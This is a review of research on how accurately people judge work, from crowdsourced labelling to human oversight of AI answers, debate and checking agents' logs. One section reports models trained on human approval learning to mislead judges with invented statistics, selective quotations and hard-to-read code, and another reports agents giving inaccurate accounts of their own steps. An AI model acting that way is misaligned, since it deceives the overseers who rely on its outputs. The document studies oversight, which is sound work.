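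The choice of task may explain the rest of the disagreement. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the early studies that found pay had no effect on quality used fairly easy tasks, and some may have varied the pay too little. Later studies found an effect on tasks where more effort produces better work. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, warns that a flat rate per item favours speed over accuracy, because slow and careful workers earn less per hour. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes.

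Effort also depends on whether people think anyone will use their work. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 workers to mark cells in medical images, all on the same pay scale. Workers told they were helping cancer researchers labelled more images but no more accurately. Those told their labels would be thrown away found about 7% fewer cells than those told nothing about the purpose. Workers could quit at any point, and more did when they expected their labels to be discarded, so the groups may have differed in more than motivation.

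### Paying people to skip

A requester can also pay people to skip the items they aren't sure about. Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule for this in *Double or Nothing*. It uses questions with known answers, hidden among the others. The requester chooses how confident a worker should be before answering. The bonus grows with each hidden question answered correctly, stays the same for each one skipped, and drops to zero if any is answered wrong.

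Suppose the requester wants answers only from workers who are at least 75% sure, hides three such questions and offers at most $1. The bonus starts at 0.75³ dollars, or 42 cents, and each correct answer divides it by 0.75, so three correct answers bring it to $1. A worker who has answered two correctly and is 60% sure of the third can skip it and keep 75 cents, or answer it for a 60% chance of $1, worth 60 cents on average. Skipping pays more on average below 75% confidence, and answering pays more above it. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule has this property and also pays the minimum to workers who get every hidden question they attempt wrong.

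Shah and Zhou tried the skipping rule on nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, with 35 workers per task for each payment scheme. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who earned a fixed amount per correct answer. When several workers' answers were combined by majority vote, the skipping rule usually still led to fewer errors, often half as many or less, at about the same cost or lower. Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary because workers had little time to get used to the rule.

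Withholding the whole bonus for one wrong answer to a hidden question penalizes accurate workers when the answer key has errors. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect worker who answers three hidden questions has a 14% chance of losing the bonus (1 − 0.95³). The hidden questions also have to resemble the rest of the work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), people who compared AI answers were more accurate on ordinary items if they had got two hidden questions right. But the ordinary items included only those where a trained model's confidence was above 90%, so the result may not hold for difficult comparisons.

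A payment rule that rewards skipping also requires people to know when they are unsure. The Nairobi students rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average for both the card problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test, although they got most of the answers wrong. Such a rule would do little to stop errors like these. It works best when people can tell that a photograph is too blurred or a word too faint to make out.

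### Which errors can effort remove?

These experiments suggest that effort removes errors of inattention but not errors of understanding. A worker who missed a typing error can find it on a second reading, but a student who doesn't see why the brown card matters may still not turn it over after studying the four cards for another minute.

This explanation is circular if the only reason for calling an error "inattention" is that a bonus removed it. Ho and colleagues suggest an independent check: before offering any bonus, a requester can run a small trial to see whether workers who spend longer do better. In their own data, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typing errors found and 0.17 more correct picture pairs, but time spent was not significantly related to accuracy on handwriting or accented speech. Bonuses helped on the first two tasks and not on the others, but with only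 four tasks, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

The Nairobi results also fit this pattern. Students who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right, and the large bonus improved accuracy only slightly. But all these findings about time are correlations, and Venanzi and colleagues' data show how much such correlations can vary between items. A better trial would randomly give some judges more time.

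The Cognitive Reflection Test lies between the two kinds of error. The students knew enough arithmetic to solve the bat-and-ball problem, and anyone who adds up the tempting answer will see that the total is too high. But even with a month's income at stake, about half of the answers were wrong. Error rates seem to depend on whether people would recognise the error if they looked again, and whether anything prompts them to look. This also fits long monitoring tasks, where telling Mackworth's observers to pay attention didn't help but a telephone call did.

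By this reasoning, more time or better pay should help people copy data, find misspellings, compare pictures and notice a statement in the middle of a passage. It should help less when a programmer doesn't know the software library, or when a teacher shares a video narrator's mistaken belief about when cells copy their DNA. In one study of people overseeing AI, a bonus made no detectable difference. More effort may help a checker notice missing evidence if they know what the argument needs, but a checker who doesn't know will probably reread the incomplete argument and accept it.

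Many oversight tasks involve both errors that more time would reduce and errors that may need a different fix. More time would probably have helped the judges in Thakur and colleagues' study notice the statements they overlooked in cited passages. Judges who rely on what they already know might instead need different instructions, such as to mark the words in the passage that support each part of the sentence.

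## How accurate are people at judging answers written by an AI?

People who check an AI system's answer usually read its conclusion, and a fluent argument for it, before forming an opinion. In several experiments since 2022, people who judged answers this way were wrong from a quarter to more than half of the time. The crowd workers who had at least a second to look at each dog photograph were wrong 2 to 4% of the time. Much of the difference is because the AI questions were harder, but seeing the answer first also changes how people judge.

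Anchoring is one likely reason, and it may explain why judges in the citation study chose GPT-4o's label more often once they had seen it. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's solution is right and overlook signs that it isn't, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects an AI to be right may check its argument mainly by looking for evidence that supports it.

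### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

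Participants' average accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% with the chatbot. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better on average by always copying its answer.

Participants were much less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, which the averages don't show. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the chatbot got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) caught the error. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. In the 576 cases where the chatbot was right, participants accepted its answer about 82% of the time and wrongly rejected it about 18% of the time.

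Even the 38% figure overstates how often people recognized wrong answers. In 20 of the 72 cases it counts, the chatbot had changed its mind and supported the correct answer during the conversation. In four others, participants seem to have recorded the opposite of what they meant, so they were right by accident. In eight more, they had looked the answer up, already knew it or learned nothing useful from the chatbot. In the remaining 40, or 21% of all 192 cases, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

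These participants knew little about the subjects, so deferring to the AI was a reasonable way to get answers right. But a judge who accepts every answer catches none of the wrong ones, and their approval is no evidence that a particular answer is correct.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two short arguments by the AI, one for each answer. This made no significant difference to their overall improvement. But those participants moved less towards the chatbot's answer, and they were more accurate than the others on the questions it got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

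Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and this had no detectable effect either. The result is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because the bonus depended on GPT-3.5's accuracy rather than on the participants' own answers. Participants would earn it only if imitating their way of asking questions made GPT-3.5 at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody earned it.

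### Twenty minutes of online research

The participants in that study had little time and could not look anything up. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and gave them 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. The freelancers rated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

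Freelancers with the list of suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. The list may not have helped because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. They had probably found support for some of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion.

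More pay did not clearly improve accuracy. The last 39 freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer, and those without the list scored 74%, the same as freelancers without it in the earlier group. The researchers changed other instructions at the same time, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the same AI answer led people to make the same errors instead of random ones.

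These results suggest that people should research a question before they see the AI's answer. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree on about 62% of two-choice questions (0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25), and 89% of those shared answers would be right. Somebody would still have to settle the other 38%, but they would know which questions needed more work. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some questions are hard for both.

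### When people and an AI do better together

An earlier experiment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a more encouraging result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted judges who knew less than the AI they were questioning, so in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* they used specialised exam questions and gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People who could question an AI assistant were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it.

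Five people worked on each task, but the researchers left out the best one, which suited the purpose of the experiment but meant the results came from only four people per task. On the exam questions, the person left out had scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the other four, and had beaten the assistant.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer to an exam question, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.5 when they ended up right. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

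That strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, even if the person can't spot a bad argument. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers to a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. They score 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%. If, instead of guessing, they accept the answers of an assistant that is right 75% of the time, they score 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%. The team beats the assistant by ten points because the person knows some things the assistant doesn't, so the advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

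The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have talked longer about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the result on the short stories, where conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Other research on teams of people and AI fits the idea that the person has to contribute something. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

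### Training an AI on human approval

Developers often train an AI on people's ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the AI to give answers with higher predicted ratings. The AI learns to give correct answers if judges reliably prefer them, but it can also learn to give wrong answers that look right if judges approve of those.

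In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models from 2023. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For 250 questions per task, people judged outputs from the model before and after training, without being told which version had produced them.

For the reading task, 35 people with experience in teaching, writing or similar work had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

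The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using ratings from people who had judged similar arguments and the other using general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The programming model had no human ratings, so the researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests. They chose that rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

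| Task and source of the reward | Error rate before → after | Miss rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

(The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, the final error rate is worse than guessing. The judges put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

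The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The original model had sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which was easy to notice. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied more on their tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the judge was fooled by the trained model's program but not by the original's, even though the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58%.

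When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, these small models gave better answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So persuasion wasn't the only way the models could raise their scores, which points to the original reward as the cause of the misleading answers.

The three-minute time limit is a more serious problem. The passages normally take at least 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the argument. The result applies best to people who can't check everything, and it may not hold for judges with more time. The rates are also poor estimates for current AI systems, which are far more capable and are trained differently.

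### Debate and one-sided advice

In debate, a second AI has a reason to point out flaws in the first one's argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. They assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024). In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges agreed more often with more capable consultants, which made their verdicts less accurate.

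Many of these experiments hid the passage containing the answer, so debaters could help simply by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains over consultancy were smaller in later work on mathematics, coding and logic. A judge who already has all the evidence but can't follow it may get less from a debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, which most of them already had opinions about. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of verdicts went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after one-sided advice. Another 55.6% stayed right after a debate and 40.5% after one-sided advice. The two figures add up to about 64% for debate and 63% for one-sided advice, which suggests that they are shares of all verdicts. If so, these judges gave up about 13% of their correct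 opinions after a debate and 36% after one-sided advice. One-sided advice also more often increased the confidence of judges who were wrong and stayed wrong.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), compared people's verdicts after a debate with their earlier beliefs. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028), but people were still wrong 42% of the time. The accuracy figures match 38 and 53 correct verdicts out of 92, so the sample may have been small. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related topics, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and a p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence of a real effect.

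A consultant that is wrong half of the time is also a weak baseline to compare debate with. A real AI system normally argues for the answer it chose, and someone who always defers to a system that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a leading AI model arguing for its own answer did. The closest evidence is from their own first study, in which reading arguments for both sides helped only when the chatbot was wrong. An overseer might still accept somewhat lower average accuracy to catch more wrong answers.

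### Checking what an AI agent did

An AI agent that uses a web browser to shop or look something up leaves a record of its steps, often with screenshots. The person who checks the agent's work has to decide whether it did what the user wanted, and the answer may depend on one detail in a long record.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had two people independently review records of 106 web tasks and judge whether an AI agent had succeeded at each. The annotators had practised on ten examples with known answers, but they disagreed on 22 tasks (21%). If every task has one right verdict, at least 10% of their individual verdicts were wrong. Some disagreements may not be errors, though, because users differ in what they would accept. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a table through one website may or may not mind if it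 uses another.

The annotators then saw the verdict and reasoning of an AI program that checks agents' work. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from "success" to "failure". Anchoring could explain some of the changes, but others were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a house-cleaning recommendation because the agent had selected weekly cleaning on a website. The AI checker pointed out that the agent had found the recommended cleaner elsewhere and never confirmed that the cleaner offered weekly visits. Seeing the same reasoning did little to reduce disagreement among the annotators, who still disagreed on 18 tasks.

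Failed work that people accepted as successful also seems to be common in published data. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 records that human annotators on another project had labelled successful, and rejected eight (27%). In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose a picture of a phone screen. The 27% is a share of accepted work, not the share of failures that the annotators missed, and it partly reflects the expert's own rules about what counts as success.

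Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check such records in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three of the six users noticed. In another task, a user read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an order and believed this, though the basket on the screen held only two.

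In the second study, the researchers summarised finished tasks in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each of the user's requirements. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The displays covered different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the impression a flowchart gives even if one step went wrong.

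The third study tested an improved checklist that also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which the agent had done incorrectly. They used the ordinary record for four tasks and the improved checklist for the other four. They had about five minutes per task and could search the web.

Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two verdicts in 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. Accuracy improved only because false alarms fell from two to none. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. But people who missed one were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

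The checklist's green ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A display based on independent evidence might do better.

### Why the error rates are so high

Most people who label photographs can recognise what they see, and nobody is arguing for the wrong label. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people scored 55% on two-choice questions without help, about what they would score if they knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest. They knew little that would help them test the chatbot's argument, and a few more minutes of attention would not have given them that knowledge. People who check an agent's record usually have the knowledge they need, and their errors look more like the missed details and omissions in ordinary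 proofreading and inspection.

The choice of questions also inflates the error rates. Researchers need enough wrong answers to measure how often people catch them, so they include a far larger share than a good AI system would produce. If people miss more than half of the wrong answers but rarely reject right ones, their overall error rate rises with the share of wrong answers.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled medical exam questions, about 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and had clinicians evaluate its answers and reasoning. On the questions with the most reliable reference answers, a clinician working alone correctly judged only 58% of GPT-4's answers, while rejecting every answer would have scored 72%.

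The last column of the next table shows the estimated overall error rate if 10% of the AI's answers were wrong and people missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the studies.

| Judges and task | AI answers that were wrong | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Overall error rate | Overall error rate if 10% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts questioning a chatbot (Recchia and colleagues) | 25% | 63% | 18% | 29% | 22% |
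| Employees checking agents' records, both displays (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 50% | 46% | 4% | 25% | 8% |
| Clinician judging medical answers (*FindTheFlaws*) | 72% | 56% | 8% | 42% | 13% |

With a more typical mix of answers, the clinician's overall error rate would be less than a third as high. The miss rate would not fall, and it could rise if people became less suspicious as errors became rare. The clinicians' results give a hint that suspicion matters. Partway through, the researchers told them that the AI did badly on these questions. One doctor, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with the AI on 58% of questions instead of 69%, and with the answer key on 58% instead of 46%. The nine others, who divided the same questions among them, did not change. The later questions may also have been different, so the warning might not have caused the one doctor's change.

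Selecting questions that an AI gets wrong can inflate the miss rate too, if those questions are also unusually hard for people. That seems likely for the medical questions, on which clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes and still often disagreed with the answer key. But the questions an AI gets wrong aren't always hard for people. *FindTheFlaws* also includes short programs with bugs that GPT-4 had overlooked, and programmers correctly judged 98% of the programs in that collection.

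Other choices by researchers make people look more accurate than they are. In the same work, experts judged about 90% of sentences correctly in AI-written arguments about law, and 92% in arguments about Lojban. But the researchers had first removed sentences that reviewers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

A low overall error rate can also make a human check look more useful than it is. If the non-experts in the table judged all the answers from an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, 7.8% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong, and they would reject 18% of the correct answers.

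## Do people judge better when a question is split into small steps?

People who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge one piece of it. Ought gives the example of asking whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. That question splits into one about the patients and one about the researchers. Answering the one about the patients depends partly on whether there was a placebo, which can be checked by looking for a paragraph of the report that mentions one. A person who knows little about medicine can read a paragraph and tell whether it mentions a placebo.

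Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into small tasks, with each person doing one task and knowing little about the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand tasks to 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If every assistant has 100 assistants too, about 10,000 people contribute some 2,500 hours of thought. AI developers are interested because they could record people doing the small tasks, train an AI to imitate them, and then run many copies of it. Iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training safe AI, depends on factored cognition.

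The hypothesis requires people to judge the small pieces reliably. It also requires correct verdicts on the pieces to combine into a correct verdict on the whole, which may not happen even if every judge is perfect.

### Ought's argument experiment

In Ought's 2020 experiment, an expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. One of the resulting "claim trees", slightly simplified, looked like this:

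- **Claim:** The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the world despite a Chinese ban.
  - **Subclaim 1:** The reviewer emphasizes what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - **Subclaim 2:** The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese communism.
  - **Subclaim 3:** The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
  - **Subclaim 4:** The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

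The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step at a time. Some read a single subclaim with its quotations and rated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and rated how likely that made the main claim. If the combined ratings for any step were too low, the whole claim failed.

This claim is false, but it passed. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. None of the four subclaims connects the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no sentence in the review describes that gap.

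Ought collected 2,722 judgments, of which 1,552 covered the 207 steps in 49 full trees. Other judges saw the main claim either alone or with quotations but no subclaims. Those who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51, so they could not tell true claims from false ones without evidence.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
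| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With full trees, 10 of the 11 claims the judges accepted were true (91% precision), but the judges accepted only 42% of the true claims (recall). Ought considered it more important to reject false claims than to accept true ones.

These are the best results Ought could get from the data. For each row, it chose the rule for combining ratings after seeing the judgments, looking for the one that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. For full trees, the chosen rule came close to giving every judge a veto, since a step failed if roughly the lowest rating it received was below 23%. Each claim depended on an average of 32 judgments. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and with the last two, four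 in ten accepted claims were false.

The results depend so much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to accept claims, and the average rating on most steps was above 50% even when an expert had written the claim to be false.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. One more accepted false claim would have lowered the precision from 91% to 83%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 69% accuracy is about 55% to 80%. That interval doesn't account for the rule having been chosen afterwards. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and picked claims that suited small trees.

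The experiment doesn't establish whether splitting the arguments helped. Ought did not test judges who read a whole tree. The nearest comparison, between full trees and quotations alone, shows a difference of four percentage points, and Ought says its results don't show whether this difference is significant. Some judges of full trees also had more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

### Errors by judges and errors in the split

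When people judge a claim in steps and reach the wrong verdict, the fault may lie with the judges or with whoever split the claim. If a step contains enough information for the right answer and people still get it wrong, the judges made the error. If the step lacks that information, the error comes from the way the claim was split, and more careful judging won't fix it.

Splitting a question into steps can mislead even a perfect judge, as the claim about high-school activists shows, where quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Ought explains that a false claim may have a probability above 60% given only the quotation, but below 10% given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quotation is therefore right to give the higher figure. The second expert had 200 characters to correct the impression, but the necessary context might take 300 characters or be spread over a 5,000-character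 review.

Judges can also reject true claims for a similar reason. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. No short quotation conveys this, so judges who see only quotations have good reason to doubt that the film is avant-garde.

Ought reviewed the wrong verdicts under the rule that produced the nine misses and 12 false alarms described earlier, and listed what had contributed to each. Many had several causes.

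| Contributing cause | Misses (9) | False alarms (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | 0 |
| A step was too complex | 8 | 0 |
| Evidence was ambiguous, figurative or indirect | 3 | 6 |
| The claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 |
| An expert made a mistake in building the tree or choosing rebuttals | 2 | 8 |

More careful judges might have caught eight of the nine misses. In seven of those eight, the step was also too complex, so simpler steps might have prevented the error as well. The other was due to the judges alone. The listed causes of false alarms were all problems with the material that the experts gave the judges, so better judges would probably not have accepted many more of the true claims.

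Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, having several people review each claim before anyone builds a tree, and making trees larger so that each step is simpler. It had not tested any of these changes.

### Solving problems in pieces

Judging an argument is easier to split into small steps than finding an answer, because somebody has already laid out the steps. In 2018, Ought tested the harder task, finding answers, in its Relay experiments, which used mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each participant worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and in 281 attempts totaling about 47 hours, they solved four of the 40 puzzles.

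That is a poor result for puzzles that take one capable person 20 to 90 minutes, but it doesn't show that splitting the work caused the failures. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles got fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work, which may not have been enough even for one person. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced people is probably less efficient than one person working alone, and said they had not made a rigorous comparison.

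The relays show how errors survive when nobody has time to understand the whole problem. In the longest chain, of 41 participants, a one-line bug lasted until the end because nobody could find it in their ten minutes. Participants also usually needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's work instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. It helped to restate the problem simply, write tests for each part and list the next tasks.

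Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people answered questions together by splitting them into subquestions, a method called factored cognition. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and people usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. Its overall impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it hesitated to draw any conclusion.

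Ought doesn't seem to have published another human experiment of this kind after 2020. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, asked whether there were newer results because the published ones didn't seem very conclusive. In 2022, Ought explained that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought's researchers often couldn't tell whether the task was unsuitable or the method didn't work, and the findings seemed unlikely to apply to other tasks. By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to answer the small questions.

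### Can hard questions be split at all?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that some problems require more understanding than anyone can gain from a small piece. He imagines workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and leave at the end of it. He thinks that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand, only by following the steps of a program that none of them understood.

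Yudkowsky's main concern is safety. If no worker understands the result, none of them can tell whether it will do good or harm, so their good intentions don't make it safe. The same problem could affect people who judge an AI's work piece by piece, because a plan made of harmless steps can still be harmful, and someone who sees only one step can't tell.

In his replies alongside the criticism, Christiano agrees that these difficulties are real. But he expects that people who each have little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thinks the dispute is partly about whether mental work can be divided, and suggests looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

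Defenders of factored cognition also reply that the human experiments were too small and the participants too inexperienced. Ought hoped to show that trees with five levels would work for more claims than trees with two. And if copies of one AI do all the small tasks, they can learn once how to work together well, while every new person has to learn it again. Critics answer that large organisations already divide mental work among many people and often do it badly, even when most of those people mean well. They add that a scheme may fail if there is even one essential question that nobody can split.

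The film-review experiment gives the defenders some support, because half of the false alarms involved evidence too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree to handle. But a larger tree has more steps at which judges can make mistakes. The experiment is less relevant to Yudkowsky's objection, since anyone can understand a film review by reading it.

### Later experiments with people

In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) measured how well people do each part of the task separately. They gave 40 crowd workers questions that require several facts, such as where the 40th US president was born, along with paragraphs containing the answers.

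| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer the whole question | 80% |
| Split the question into simple ones | 78% |
| Answer one simple question | 84% |
| Combine the simple answers into a final one | 97% |
| Say whether a question is simple or needs several facts | 68% |

Single steps were only slightly easier than whole questions. If a question needs two facts and errors are independent, people who answer each part separately and then combine the answers would be right about 69% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 for the two parts, × 0.97 for combining them), compared with 80% for people who answer the whole question. If people also split the question themselves, the figure would fall to about 54%.

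This comparison is rough because each task had only about six questions and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The 54% is probably too low, because the most common fault in splitting was leaving out an obvious last step, such as comparing two dates. Still, splitting may not help much, because shorter questions don't prevent the usual errors. On both whole questions and single steps, participants usually went wrong by confusing people with similar names or by answering a different question from the one asked, such as "who" instead of "when".

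Splitting a question may help more when an AI gives advice. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that contained several facts. One claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. Some people judged the whole claim with an AI's advice, while others first worked through the separate facts.

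He and colleagues found that working in steps did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. People who worked in steps relied less on the AI, which protects against bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. They may have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers also asked some participants to rate how useful each supporting document was, hoping to make them read more carefully. Those participants did worse, probably because of the extra mental effort.

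AI systems can now split at least some questions into small steps too. In *FineVerify* (2026), a model checks the answers of AI search agents by turning each question into a list of requirements and checking the answer against each one. Human reviewers found that 59 of 60 splits kept all the original requirements. They also agreed with 256 of 266 verdicts on single requirements (96%), though seeing the AI's verdicts first may have anchored them. Questions like these are easy to split because an answer is right if it meets every requirement on the list.

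Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of questions. They chose the 191 on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and passed about a fifth of them, those on which its confidence was low, to people recruited online. It then combined all the answers.

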